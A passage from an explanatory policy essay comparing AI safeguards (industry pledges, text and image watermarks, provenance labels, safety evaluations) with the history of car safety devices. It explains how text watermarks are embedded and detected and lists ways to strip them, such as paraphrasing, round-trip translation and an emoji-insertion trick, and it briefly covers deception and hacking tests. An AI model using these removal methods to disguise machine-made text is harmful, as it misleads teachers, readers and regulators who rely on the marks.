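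The institute's seven reviewers graded nine companies, from C+ for Anthropic to F for xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that the institute has long campaigned on catastrophic AI risk and that several reviewers share its concerns. A different panel might have graded more generously. But the retreat on pausing is visible in the companies' own documents.

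New pledges followed in September 2026. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the industry must slow its progress at the frontier and promised outside evaluators permanent, employee-level access. Sam Altman committed OpenAI to the same step, according to *Who Can Say No?* (2026). This promise should be easier to check than most earlier ones, because the evaluators will know whether they have access.

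### When a common rule helps both companies

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), all then working at OpenAI, offered an explanation in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* for why companies would make such promises and then weaken them. Safety work takes time and money, and a company that spends more on it than its rivals do puts itself at a competitive disadvantage. Each company might prefer that everyone be careful, yet be unwilling to be careful if its rivals are not.

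In an invented example, two companies each earn $100 million a year from similar AI models. A safeguard that refuses dangerous requests costs $5 million a year to run. It sometimes refuses harmless requests too, so if only one company has it, customers worth $20 million a year move to the other. Every model without the safeguard also costs each company $10 million a year, because its misuse puts customers off AI in general.

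| | Company A earns | Company B earns |
|---|---|---|
| Neither has the safeguard | $80 million | $80 million |
| Only A has it | $65 million | $110 million |
| Only B has it | $110 million | $65 million |
| Both have it | $95 million | $95 million |

A earns $15 million more by leaving the safeguard out, whatever B does. The same is true for B, so neither adopts it and each earns $80 million. A rule that binds both would raise each company's earnings to $95 million. A company can therefore sincerely ask for a rule while declining to adopt the safeguard on its own.

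The result depends on how many customers would leave. If a company that adopted the safeguard alone lost less than $5 million from departing customers, it would come out ahead without any rule, because it would avoid $10 million of harm from its own model and pay $5 million to run the safeguard. If the safeguard cost more than $20 million a year to run, a rule would leave both companies worse off, though the rule could still be worthwhile for society if misuse hurt enough people outside the two companies.

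Some of the lost customers may also be the ones the safeguard is meant to stop. In a scenario from *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a collection of strategic dilemmas for testing AI models, a company with strict safeguards loses "high-paying borderline and malicious users" to a laxer rival. The company loses revenue without any benefit to society, because those users can do the same harm with the rival's model.

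A pledge can substitute for a rule if each company can see what the other is doing. Suppose A secretly drops the safeguard. It gains $15 million a year until B notices and follows, and after that it earns $15 million a year less than if both had kept the pledge. If B follows after a month, A has gained only $1.25 million and then loses that much every month. If B never notices, A keeps gaining $15 million a year. This is why the published figures mattered so much to the braking pledge, and why a promise about hidden security measures is weaker than one about a visible product.

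Askell and colleagues list five conditions that make cooperation more likely: companies trust one another, they gain a lot if all of them cooperate, a company that cooperates alone loses little, a company that cheats gains little, and everyone suffers badly if all of them cheat. The retreat from pausing fits this analysis. The Future of Life Institute notes that Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the option of a pause in 2026, but only if well-resourced companies in several countries, including China, stopped at the same time on verifiable terms. In the example, that is like offering to move from $80 million to $95 million while refusing to risk $65 million. This position is reasonable for each company, but it means that no company will pause first.

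Recent theory gives somewhat more reason to expect cooperation without a government. In the model in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two firms choose how fast to develop AI, and if they get too far ahead of safety research, they risk a disaster that ends both firms' profits. At intermediate levels of risk, either racing or restraint can be stable, so the outcome depends on what each firm expects the other to do. But *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), which summarizes work of this kind, notes that restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide what their models can do.

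Pledges may be least reliable among developers that are behind. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people playing a simplified race were more likely to choose unsafe development when they were behind. Executives may not behave like players in a game, but Chrysler and GM also had more reason than Toyota to resent a braking requirement in 2019, because they had the most catching up to do.

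### Comparing the safeguards feature by feature

AI safeguards differ from one another as much as airbags differ from catalytic converters, so each needs its own comparison with cars.

| | Car devices | Watermarks | Evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gains? | Mostly the buyer, except with the catalytic converter | Mostly people who later see or hear the content | Users for everyday faults, outsiders for misuse and disasters |
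| Can a buyer see it? | Usually, though not how good it is | Only with a detector | Only if someone publishes the results |
| Can anyone measure its effect? | Yes, from crashes or exhaust | Detection yes, less deception hardly | Only in part |
| What does it cost in performance? | Usually little | Usually little | Delay, and lost abilities if the results lead to restrictions |
| Can users remove it? | Often | Often, by altering the content | They cannot undo a test, but can sometimes undo the restrictions that follow |
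| Does it work yet? | Belts and stability control did when mandated, converters and airbags only partly | Partly | Partly |

On the first question, the watermark looks most like the catalytic converter. Someone who generates an image gets almost nothing from a hidden mark in it, and anyone who wants to pass the image off as a photograph is better off without one. Customers have more reason to pay for some evaluations than for others. A hospital would pay to know that a model gives reliable medical advice, just as a driver pays for an airbag, but it has much less reason to pay for a test of whether the model could help a stranger make a weapon. Askell and colleagues expect companies to underinvest in this kind of protection, because the people it would protect are not their customers.

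Buyers also find AI safety hard to judge. Askell and colleagues compare machine learning to aviation software, which passengers cannot inspect. Seat-belt buyers in the 1950s had a milder version of this problem because they could not tell strong belts from weak ones. Independent testing and certification helped them and could also help AI buyers, if the testers know what to measure.

A technology-forcing rule needs a target that a regulator can measure, and some of the worst AI risks do not yet have one. The 1970 Clean Air Act could set a limit of 3.4 grams of carbon monoxide per mile and leave carmakers to work out how to meet it. Nobody has an equivalent number for the risk that people lose control of an AI system. In the frameworks that Stelling and colleagues studied, every company scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk it would accept, and none proved that its protections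 against misuse were strong enough. A technology-forcing rule would therefore be premature for these risks. It is more promising for watermarks, because researchers can at least count how often a detector finds the mark.

Safety measures also differ in how much they reduce performance. A seat belt does not slow a car down, but a model that refuses dangerous chemistry questions may also refuse a chemist's legitimate ones. Testing mainly delays release, which hurts a company if the first to release a product wins the market. Askell and colleagues caution that the first company may not win, because later entrants can learn from its research and mistakes.

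### Where AI is easier and where it is harder

Two differences make safeguards easier to spread in AI than in cars. One is that AI has few leading developers. The Frontier Model Forum, the industry's main safety association, had six members at the end of 2024, while the braking pledge needed 20 carmakers. Members of a small group can watch one another more easily. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* also cites a model in which splitting an industry among more firms shifts its resources toward speed.

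A developer can also update a hosted model, one that runs on the developer's own computers, for every user at once, whereas a new car device takes at least 16 years to reach nine-tenths of the vehicles on American roads. But the developer can also withdraw a safeguard from everyone overnight. Ford could drop crankcase ventilation from its new cars in 1964, but not from those it had already sold.

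None of this applies to models that anyone can download. A user with the weights and some skill can retrain the model to remove its restrictions, and the developer cannot recall the copies. Mistral, which publishes its weights, told Axios that openness lets businesses build in the controls they need, and that outside scrutiny is a check on a few companies deciding in private what is safe. That is a fair argument for many uses, but the controls one business adds do not stop somebody else from removing the restrictions on another copy.

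Foreign rivals are a related problem. Car rules apply to every car sold in a country, so American law bound Toyota as much as Ford. A government can regulate hosted AI services the same way, but it can hardly stop people from downloading models from abroad. In the two-company example, if a third company beyond the rule's reach takes $20 million in business from each of the other two once they adopt the safeguard, each of the two gains $15 million from the rule but loses $20 million. Both then have good reason to oppose it.

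Car regulators could also use crash data to check whether a safety device worked. The 2025 study of automatic braking drew on 21.2 million police reports, enough to reveal the effect of even a weak device. A catastrophe that has never happened provides no such data. Stelling and colleagues argue that AI companies therefore cannot rely on learning from accidents as older industries did, because the first one might be irreversible. That is a good reason to act early, but without accident data a useless rule could stay in force for years before anyone noticed.

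AI safeguards age quickly. People find new ways around them and build new tools on top of old models, so a safeguard can weaken even if the model does not change. In their frameworks, Microsoft promises new tests at least every six months, and the South Korean company Naver promises them every three months or whenever performance rises sixfold. Congress ordered the automatic braking rule for cars in 2021, but the rule's first deadline is 2029. An AI rule that required a particular technique and took that long would be obsolete before it took effect.

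### What advocates and critics of rules take from transport history

Both sides of the argument over AI rules appeal to transport history. In September 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, asked three scholars to lead a study of how the state should approach generative AI. The resulting report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), uses seat belts to argue that safety and innovation need not conflict. It cites a federal estimate that belts have saved more than 8,900 lives a year over four decades. Requiring belts did not stop cars from carrying people, make them unaffordable or put American carmakers at a disadvantage. The requirement also became normal, although 65 percent of Americans still opposed laws that made people wear belts in 1984.

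Bommasani and colleagues admit that the comparison is imperfect. AI changes many times faster than cars did, and computing crosses borders. Drivers can also reduce their own risk by buckling up, whereas individuals cannot opt out of AI's effects on society. This last difference strengthens the case for rules, because more of the benefit of safeguards goes to people other than those who adopt them.

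A more serious objection is that the 1968 mandate achieved little until laws and habit got people to wear their belts. Belts were also a proven device that millions of people had already bought. Their history supports requiring safeguards that work, but offers much less support for requiring experimental ones. Bommasani and colleagues largely avoid this problem. They endorse no particular bill and mainly propose disclosure, outside testing, protection for whistleblowers and a system for reporting harmful incidents, which would give AI its nearest equivalent to crash records.

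Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) draw a different lesson from cars in *Unsafe at any AUC*, whose title echoes Ralph Nader's book. They argue that safety depends on a whole system of people, incentives and machines rather than on any part of it. They cite a health care model that used patients' past costs to measure how sick they were. Because less money is spent on Black patients with the same conditions, the model underestimated their needs, even though its developers had worried about bias. This is a useful warning against treating a watermark or a passed test as proof of safety. But individual parts still matter, because a law requiring people to wear seat belts cannot protect them in cars that have none.

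The R Street Institute's *What the driverless car debate can teach us about AI*, by Kevin Frazier and Adam Thierer, uses the history of driverless cars to argue against hasty AI rules. Two bills in 2017 would have created a national framework for such cars, but both failed after opposition from safety advocates, unions, trial lawyers and insurers. More than 278,000 people died on American roads from 2018 to 2024, and Frazier and Thierer argue that earlier adoption of driverless cars would have saved many of them. They see the same danger in the more than 1,500 AI proposals pending across the country, and want Congress to stop states from regulating how companies train, test and launch leading models.

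Frazier and Thierer are right that delay can kill and that its victims are hard to see. Slow approval of an AI system that improves medical care would do the same kind of harm. But the death toll is weak evidence of what the bills would have achieved, as they partly concede. Even if every new vehicle from 2018 on had been driverless, which no manufacturer could have managed, driverless vehicles would have averaged only about a fifth of the fleet over those seven years. The bills were also a form of regulation, so their failure is a better argument for one national rule than for none, and Frazier and Thierer do call for a national framework. They also accept that seat belts and backup cameras made driving safer.

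Airbags are better evidence for their warning. American regulators wrote the airbag crash test before anyone had much experience with airbags on the road, and the test led carmakers to build bags forceful enough to kill some children. An AI test written too early could also push developers toward the wrong design, and without crash records, regulators might take longer to notice and correct the mistake than they did with airbags.

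## Watermarks and provenance labels for AI output, 2023 to 2026

An AI developer can mark its models' output with a watermark hidden in the content or with a provenance label. The label is a visible notice, or signed data attached to a file, that says how the content was made. Researchers published a workable text watermark in January 2023, but for more than three years Google was the only leading developer known to use one in its main products. That changed within a few months in 2026, when a European mandate took effect.

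### How a text watermark works

A language model writes one token, a word or part of a word, at a time. At each step it scores every token in its vocabulary, turns the scores into probabilities and picks a token at random according to them. *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer et al., 2023) describes a way to hide a signal in those picks. Before each pick, a program uses a secret key and the preceding text to divide the vocabulary at random into a favored part, for example half, and the rest. It adds a small bonus to the score of every favored token, and the model picks as usual. The favored part changes at every step, so no particular word becomes noticeably more common.

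If the bonus multiplies the odds of a favored token by seven, a model that was evenly split between favored and other tokens will pick a favored one seven times in eight. But a model that assigned 99 percent probability to one token outside the favored half will still pick that token about 93 percent of the time. The signal is therefore strong where many words would do, and faint in arithmetic or statements of fact.

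The detector needs the key and the text, but not the model or the user's request. It works out which half was favored at each step and counts the favored tokens. If a text has T tokens, of which G are favored, and the favored share of the vocabulary is γ, the test statistic is

z = (G − γT) ÷ √(Tγ(1 − γ))

The numerator is the number of favored tokens beyond what chance would give, and the denominator is the standard deviation, the typical size of chance variation. In a text of 200 tokens with half the vocabulary favored, chance gives 100 favored tokens with a standard deviation of about 7.1. A text with 140 favored tokens is about 5.7 standard deviations above chance, and fewer than one in 100 million texts written without the key would score that high. Kirchenbauer and colleagues discuss a threshold of 4, which wrongly flags about three in 100,000 such texts.

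The next table shows the formula's results for texts of different lengths in which 70 percent of tokens are favored. The last column gives them for the case where someone then replaces a randomly chosen quarter of the tokens.

| Tokens | Favored tokens | Standard deviations above chance | After the edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 35 | 2.8 | 1.6 |
| 100 | 70 | 4.0 | 2.3 |
| 200 | 140 | 5.7 | 3.2 |
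| 400 | 280 | 8.0 | 4.5 |

If the favored half of the vocabulary depends on the preceding token, replacing a quarter of the tokens removes nearly half the signal. A token keeps its signal only if both it and the one before it survive, which happens 56 percent of the time (0.75 × 0.75). If the favored half depends on the four preceding tokens, only 24 percent of the signal survives. Using more of the preceding text therefore makes the watermark easier to break, though it also makes the pattern harder for outsiders to work out.

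### A watermark that keeps the odds

Favoring half the vocabulary makes some words more likely than the model would have made them. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist then working at OpenAI, had devised a method in fall 2022 that avoids this. For each candidate token, the program uses the key and the preceding tokens to generate a random-looking number r between 0 and 1. It then calculates r^(1/p), where p is the probability the model gives the token, and picks the token with the highest result.

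Suppose "overcast" has a probability of 0.6 and is assigned an r of 0.5, while "gray" has a probability of 0.4 and is assigned an r of 0.8. Raising each r to the power of one over the word's probability gives 0.31 and 0.57, so the model writes "gray," which has the higher result. Over many draws, the model still chooses "overcast" 60 percent of the time, as it would without a watermark. The detector recalculates r for every token in a text. The average is one-half in unmarked text but higher in marked text, because a high r made each token more likely to be chosen. For a token with a probability of 0.5 the average is two-thirds, while a token that was certain to be chosen adds no signal.

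Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) says that Claude models use a version of SynthID-Text, a Google DeepMind method from the same family. Some users objected strongly. Daring Fireball's *Anthropic’s ‘Watermark’ Text Adulteration in Claude Is a Perversion of Writing* (2026) called it unacceptable for a tool to give up any clarity or meaning to embed hidden clues. Aaronson replied in *Anthropic’s LLM watermarking* that the model already chose at random among many equally good versions, so changing the source of randomness does not make the text worse.

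The available evidence favors Aaronson. Google served a watermarked model to some users of its Gemini chatbot and found no statistically significant difference in their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In a controlled study, people who compared marked and unmarked answers side by side saw no difference in quality. The objection applies more strongly to methods that favor half the vocabulary, because those change the odds that the model picks a given word.

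### How text loses its mark

OpenAI published test results for its text watermark, textGrain, in October 2026. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*, reports that the detector found the mark in about 80 percent of 200-token passages on psychology and about 95 percent of 400-token ones, but did much worse on mathematics. Detection fell to 17 percent when a quarter of the words changed.

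OpenAI set the detector to mistakenly flag 1 percent of passages without a watermark. At that setting, a school checking 1,000 essays written by students themselves would wrongly flag about ten. A stricter threshold would wrongly flag fewer students but miss more watermarked text. If the scores follow a normal distribution and the detector catches 80 percent of watermarked passages at a 1 percent error rate, the average watermarked passage scores about 3.2 standard deviations above chance. A threshold of 4 standard deviations would then catch only about a fifth of watermarked passages.

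There are easier ways to remove a watermark than changing words by hand. Translating the text into another language and back replaces nearly all the model's word choices, and so does paraphrasing it with a model that adds no watermark. A user can also ask the model to put an emoji between words and then delete the emojis. This changes the tokens that precede each word, and the detector needs the original ones to find the pattern. Newer methods try to mark the underlying meaning instead of the words, which should make removal harder. But Aaronson cites a theoretical result by Barak and colleagues suggesting that, under plausible assumptions, no watermark can be foolproof.

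A mark can also mislead when nobody has tampered with it. It shows that a model probably chose many of the words, but the ideas may be a person's. Claude chooses every word when it translates an article, but too few to leave a detectable mark when it only corrects punctuation. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) warned that press officers who use Claude to clean up or translate their own drafts could give those drafts an AI signature.

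### Images and signed files

An image watermark such as Google's SynthID changes the colors of many pixels by amounts too small to see. One program adds this pattern, and a second program trained alongside it learns to recognize the pattern. Because the pattern covers the whole picture, it can survive cropping and compression, though heavy editing weakens it.

The main standard for signed file data comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a group of software companies, camera makers, news organizations and AI developers. Software that follows the standard attaches a record of which tool made or edited the file, along with a digital fingerprint of the content, and the toolmaker signs the record with a private key. Anyone can check the signature, and if the content is later changed, it no longer matches the fingerprint. A signed record gives much firmer proof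 than a statistical test and can hold far more information than a watermark.

A provenance record stored in an image's metadata is not copied into a screenshot. OpenAI's *Supporting Europe’s work in ensuring a trustworthy AI ecosystem* (2026) lists uploads, downloads, resizing and file format changes among the ways the metadata can be lost. OpenAI therefore uses both metadata, which holds the details, and a SynthID watermark, which serves as a backup if the metadata is lost.

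| Mark | Strength | How people lose or remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Text watermark | Survives copying and pasting | Rewriting, translation, short excerpts |
| Image watermark | Can survive a screenshot | Heavy editing |
| Signed file data | Detailed and very hard to forge | Screenshots, re-saving, many uploads |

These marks don't help if the model that produced the content doesn't add them. People who run downloadable image and text models on their own computers can delete the step that adds the mark.

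### The watermark OpenAI held back

Aaronson's colleague Hendrik Kirchner built and tested the text watermark at OpenAI, but the company did not release it. In August 2024, The Wall Street Journal revealed the dispute over whether to release it. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI has a "highly accurate" ChatGPT text detector, but won't release it* (2024), the tool had been ready for about a year and was 99.9 percent effective on long enough texts.

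In April 2023 OpenAI commissioned a worldwide survey in which people supported an AI detection tool by four to one. In a survey of ChatGPT users that month, 69 percent expected such a tool to cause false accusations, and nearly 30 percent said they would use ChatGPT less if it added watermarks and a rival did not, according to the Wall Street Journal's account, quoted in Willison (2024).

The two surveys match the division between external and private benefit. The general public, who would mostly be reading AI text, wanted the mark, but many of the people writing with ChatGPT did not. A watermark is even harder to sell than a catalytic converter because it can reveal something its user might prefer to hide, which a converter does not.

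OpenAI's other stated reasons were that getting around the mark was "trivial" for a determined user and that detection might stigmatize people who use ChatGPT because English is not their first language. Both are real problems, but Aaronson says OpenAI's leaders worried mostly about customers leaving for an unmarked rival. Willison, a software developer, thought competition made the watermark both bad for business and ineffective, since cheats could switch to another company's model.

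The 30 percent figure is weak evidence of how many customers would have left, because people often don't do what they say in surveys. It also applies only if a rival leaves its output unmarked. This is the problem in the two-company example, where each firm avoids a safeguard that both could afford if they adopted it together. The survey therefore gave OpenAI a reason not to go first, but it was little help in predicting what would happen if a rule applied to every company.

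Google went first, and by October 2024 it was watermarking Gemini's text for millions of users. In a statement quoted in *Watermarking text in LLM outputs*, Google called this the first such deployment at scale, to its knowledge. This is the best evidence that a company can add a text watermark without a mandate. But Google tightly restricted who could use the detector. A student writing an essay with Gemini ran little risk that a teacher would find the watermark, so the student had little reason to switch to another chatbot. The restriction also limited the watermark's use to Aaronson's academic colleagues, who wanted to check for cheating.

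### Who wants marks

The strongest private demand is for proof that something is real. *Anthropic starts marking all of Claude's output worldwide* (Stanciuc, 2026) names the BBC, Adobe and several camera manufacturers among the adopters of the C2PA provenance standard. A news organization gains if readers can confirm that a photograph came from its own photographer, and a camera maker can sell that ability to the photographer. As with an airbag, whoever pays for the label also benefits from it.

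This demand does little to get AI output marked, because a news photographer's camera can sign genuine pictures whether or not anyone marks the fake ones. If enough genuine photographs were signed, readers might start to doubt unsigned ones, but ordinary phones would have to sign their pictures too, and websites would have to preserve and display the signatures.

Teachers, editors and others who want to identify AI text usually don't choose the model that produces it. Some pay for detectors such as Pangram, which looks for habits of style typical of AI writing and needs no watermark. A university could buy its students a chatbot that watermarks its text, but a student who wanted to cheat would use a different one.

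Legal mandates create some demand for marks, because businesses that must disclose AI content have a reason to ask for them. Anthropic, for example, gives certain companies access to its text detector so that they can check their own output.

Social networks and other platforms have mixed incentives to label AI output. Their users and advertisers may want to know what is fake. But *The Watermarking Era* (Uuk, 2026) cites Walter Pasquarelli of the University of Cambridge, who points to evidence that people engage much less with media once they know AI made it. Prominent labels therefore reduce the attention that platforms earn money from, and creators who post AI videos have the same reason to leave labels off.

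Developers adopted image marks earlier than text marks. OpenAI began adding C2PA data to its images in 2024, before any law in a major market required it, and added SynthID in May 2026. The White House pledge of 2023 may have helped bring this about, since it covered sound and images but not text. But OpenAI also considered fake images and sound more dangerous than fake text, few people complained that a mark spoiled their pictures, and the European law was already coming, so it is hard to tell how much the pledge achieved by itself.

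### The mandates

China was the first of the three big markets to put detailed labeling rules into force. California's AI Transparency Act passed in 2024, but a 2025 amendment postponed it and extended it to platforms and cameras.

| In force from | Where | Main duty |
|---|---|---|
| September 1, 2025 | China | AI services add visible labels to content that could mislead people, and hidden labels to file data; platforms check for them |
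| August 2, 2026 | European Union | Providers of newly launched AI systems mark text, images, sound and video |
| August 2, 2026 | California | Providers with over a million monthly users put hidden marks in images, sound and video, and offer a free detector |
| December 2, 2026 | European Union | Providers of systems launched before August do the same |
| January 1, 2027 | California | Large platforms show users any provenance data and do not knowingly strip it |
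| January 1, 2028 | California | Makers of new cameras and phones offer to sign what the device records |

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires marks on AI output to be "effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as this is technically feasible," taking account of cost and the state of the art (quoted in Jarovsky 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). This performance standard sets no numerical target. It avoids the problem with the early airbag test, which fixed a precise target before anyone knew enough, but it leaves companies and regulators to argue over how good a mark has to be. The maximum fine for a large company is 15 million euros or 3 percent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

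A voluntary code of practice, published in its final form in June 2026, fills in some of the detail of the law, which is binding. An earlier draft stated that "no single active marking technique suffices" and called for several layers, according to the newsletter mvidmar. The European Commission promises companies that sign the code more predictable enforcement and less paperwork, because regulators will mainly check whether they follow it. About 190 organizations had signed by the end of July. Search Engine Journal lists Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and Anthropic among those that signed the section on marking and detection.

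The code's drafters discussed a minimum text length with the main developers and set it at 200 tokens. Kalina Bontcheva, one of the drafters, said that marking reduces quality only in shorter texts. The law also exempts standard editing that does not substantially change what the user supplied, so most people who only want their grammar corrected should be unaffected.

Article 50 also requires people and organizations that publish AI content to clearly label deepfakes and AI text on matters of public interest, according to IDPC's *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026). This visible label matters to ordinary readers because they don't run detectors on what they read.

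China relies more on platforms. If a file contains a hidden label, the platform must tell viewers that AI made the content. If the label is missing but the user says they used AI, or the platform finds signs of it, the platform must warn viewers that AI may have been involved. A user can ask an AI service for output without the visible label, but the service must explain that the user becomes responsible for labeling it, and must keep a record for at least six months. Authorities can use these records to trace content to a person. American and European developers say their watermarks cannot do this, so the Chinese approach reduces privacy in a way that marking alone does not.

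California's marking requirement does not cover text. This disappointed Aaronson, who had hoped the state would solve the collective-action problem that stopped OpenAI from marking its text. Fast Company Middle East notes that no US federal law requires marks.

### What developers did when the law arrived

Anthropic said it was adding text watermarks to comply with the EU's law. It applied them worldwide because it had no lasting way to limit them to one region. By early December 2026, Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* listed text watermarks on all 19 Claude models in its table, including several more than a year old. On six of the 19, the watermark may be unreliable if a developer changes the settings that control how randomly the model picks words.

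OpenAI had held back its watermark for years. Its *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* describes a new one as a response to the same law. In October 2026, OpenAI announced that it would within weeks start marking eligible text from ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in the EU. The watermark would be off by default elsewhere, though business customers using the API could turn it on anywhere.

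| | Text | Images | Who can check text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Marked in Gemini since 2024 | SynthID | A restricted group |
| OpenAI | Marked by default only in the EU | C2PA data and SynthID | Approved researchers and expert organizations |
| Anthropic | Marked worldwide | C2PA data | Eligible organizations, such as regulators, media and schools |

OpenAI's regional launch is good evidence that the mandate, rather than a change in customer demand, brought the watermark to ChatGPT. Ford similarly kept crankcase ventilation in 1964 only in states that required it. OpenAI's stated reason was that a limited launch would let it learn from real use. That is sensible for an unreliable technology, but the company had been studying text watermarks since 2022.

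The biggest remaining gap, shown in the last column of the table, is public access to detection. A watermark that nobody can check is like a seat belt that is fitted but not worn. As of early December 2026, a member of the public who received a suspicious letter could not test it for any of the three companies' marks. OpenAI says it limits access because of missed marks and false positives. A public detector would also let cheats keep editing a text until it passed. Both are good reasons for caution, but they mean that most people who could benefit from text marks cannot yet use them directly.

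Even a reader with access to every company's detector would have to try them one by one, because each company uses its own key. A May 2026 study for the European Commission (2026) called existing techniques promising and listed a single detection approach that works across providers as one of the goals. Pictures and files are easier to check because OpenAI and Anthropic both offer free public tools, and any software that supports C2PA can read the signed data.

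### How many image generators added marks

*Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content* (Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2025) provides the best count of AI systems that marked their output before the laws took effect. Rijsbosch and colleagues examined 50 widely used image generators and judged that 38 percent (19 systems) had adequate watermarking and 8 percent (four systems) had adequate deepfake labels. The study counts each system equally, so it doesn't show what share of AI images carried a mark. A few large services produce many of those images, and Google alone had applied its SynthID watermark to more than 10 billion pieces of content, according to mvidmar.

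None of the duties in the table of laws applied when the study appeared, so its figures are a baseline. Demand, pledges and the prospect of a law had together led to proper image marking in fewer than two in five of these systems. Hidden marks were much more common than visible labels, which are harder for users to ignore and which they may dislike.

### Which routes suit marks

Subsidies would do little to spread text watermarks, though they worked well for catalytic converters in West Germany. The converter's main drawback was its price, which a tax break could offset. Anthropic says its watermark uses no extra tokens and has a negligible effect on speed, so there is hardly any expense to cover. A company that adopts watermarks first risks losing business instead, and a subsidy large enough to make up for that would mostly go to firms that expected to lose few customers.

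A voluntary pledge could solve that problem if every important rival joined and outsiders could check the results. Checking would be fairly easy, because an auditor with access to the detector could request text from each model and count how often the mark appears. But companies that had not signed would gain any customers who disliked marks. There are many such companies for text and even more for images, as the 50 systems in the 2025 study suggest.

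A mandate is therefore the most promising route for marking AI output. In 2026, a mandate led OpenAI to adopt in Europe a form of marking it had declined to adopt voluntarily, with little apparent loss of quality. There is also a strong case for requiring visible labels on content that could deceive people, since neither creators nor platforms can count on earning money from those labels. Publishers and camera makers already have reason to pay for signatures on genuine photographs, so California's planned requirement for device makers may add most by bringing signatures to ordinary phones.

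The argument against a mandate is that it mainly catches people who are not trying very hard to deceive anyone. In the early 1980s most American drivers left their catalytic converters alone because removing them took effort and gained them little. Many casual AI users will likewise leave the mark in place. But a fraudster or a hostile government has much to gain from removing it, and can do so in minutes or avoid it by using a downloaded model.

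Widespread marking could even help such deceivers. Suppose that 300 of every 1,000 pictures people see are AI-made and that 90 percent of those carry a mark everyone can read. Only 30 of the 730 unmarked pictures would be AI-made, or about 4 percent, compared with 30 percent if nothing were marked. Readers would be right to trust unmarked pictures more, but they would also extend that trust to the remaining fakes, including most of those whose makers had removed the mark.

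## Safety evaluations of AI models, 2023 to 2026

Developers and outside testers evaluate a model by giving it tasks and recording what it does. They try to find out, for example, whether it could help an attacker break into a bank or whether it tends to deceive its users. This is much harder than checking a watermark, which is fairly easy with the right detector.

### What a test involves

People who design an evaluation first choose a dangerous ability to test for, such as hacking, or a dangerous tendency, such as deception. They then set a threshold, the result at which they would consider the model dangerous. They must also decide who will run the test, how much access the testers will get, and what will happen after a bad result.

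In 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the hacking ability of Claude Mythos 5, one of Anthropic's most advanced models. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. It ran without the safeguards against hacking that Anthropic puts on its generally available models. Testers often run models without such safeguards to measure what they can do rather than how often they refuse.

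Other dangers need different methods. To assess the risk from biological weapons, testers can compare people who use the model with people who have only a search engine. To test for deception, they invent a situation in which the model could gain by lying and count how often it lies.

The setup of an evaluation strongly affects its result. If a model succeeds at a hacking task in 5 percent of attempts, a test that allows one attempt will usually record a failure. But an attacker who can try 50 times will succeed at least once about 92 percent of the time (1 − 0.95^50), if the attempts are independent. Better tools and instructions can raise the success rate further, so a low score shows only how the model performed under the testers' setup.

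Rare behavior is also hard to rule out. AISI ran its test 43 times. A model that does something dangerous in 1 percent of runs has about a 65 percent chance of never doing it in 43 runs, but it would do it about 10,000 times in a million similar tasks.

Even a perfect test of an AI model protects people only if someone responds to the result by delaying the model, adding safeguards or limiting who can use it. An airbag, by contrast, can protect people as soon as it is in the car.

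### Which tests customers pay for

Developers run many tests without outside pressure because they and their customers get most of the benefit. A developer loses customers if its model writes broken code or invents court cases. A business that lets a model read its email will want to know how easily a stranger's message could take control of the model.

Tests of whether a model can help people make weapons mainly benefit people other than the developer and its customers, and a bad result can delay a profitable product. The commercial incentive to run hacking tests is mixed, because a high score can alarm a government but also attract companies that want a model to find flaws in their own software.

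Tests of how much AI speeds up AI research are unusual because developers have strong commercial reasons both to run them and to hide the results from rivals. Governments and the public also want the results, because very fast progress could leave too little time to make new models safe. Market incentives can therefore lead a developer to run the tests without sharing the results with the people outside the company who need them.

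### Company policies and the 2026 accord

Developers first used their own safety policies to link test results to decisions. Anthropic published its policy in September 2023 and OpenAI in December 2023. Each policy names dangerous abilities and describes what the company will do when a model acquires them. The company sets the threshold for acting, runs most of the tests and can rewrite the policy. Several companies have rewritten theirs, weakening their promises to pause.

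Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, describes a threshold in Anthropic's policy of July 2026. A model generation crosses it if Anthropic observes or expects AI capabilities improving at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research. AI's contribution must also be a plausible cause of the acceleration. This threshold is more precise than most, but applying it still requires measuring the speed of progress.

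Governments also began testing models with the companies' consent. Since 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI have given the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, access to models before their release, according to the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank.

In September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns the developer xAI, signed a voluntary accord with President Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The accord at first had no dates, but in December the companies agreed to hire external auditors, form internal teams to monitor safety and announce a timetable for technical controls by the end of the year (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). They also promised to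 have minimum internal standards for those controls by the end of January 2027, and to aim for a review by an independent board committee.

The accord's dates make it easier to check than most earlier AI pledges, since anyone can ask on January 1 whether a company has an auditor. But the accord sets no deadline for finishing the audits. Each company also hires its own auditor, so it has a reason to prefer a lenient one. The carmakers' braking pledge worked better in this respect because it set a result the cars had to achieve.

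### Laws in Europe, California and New York

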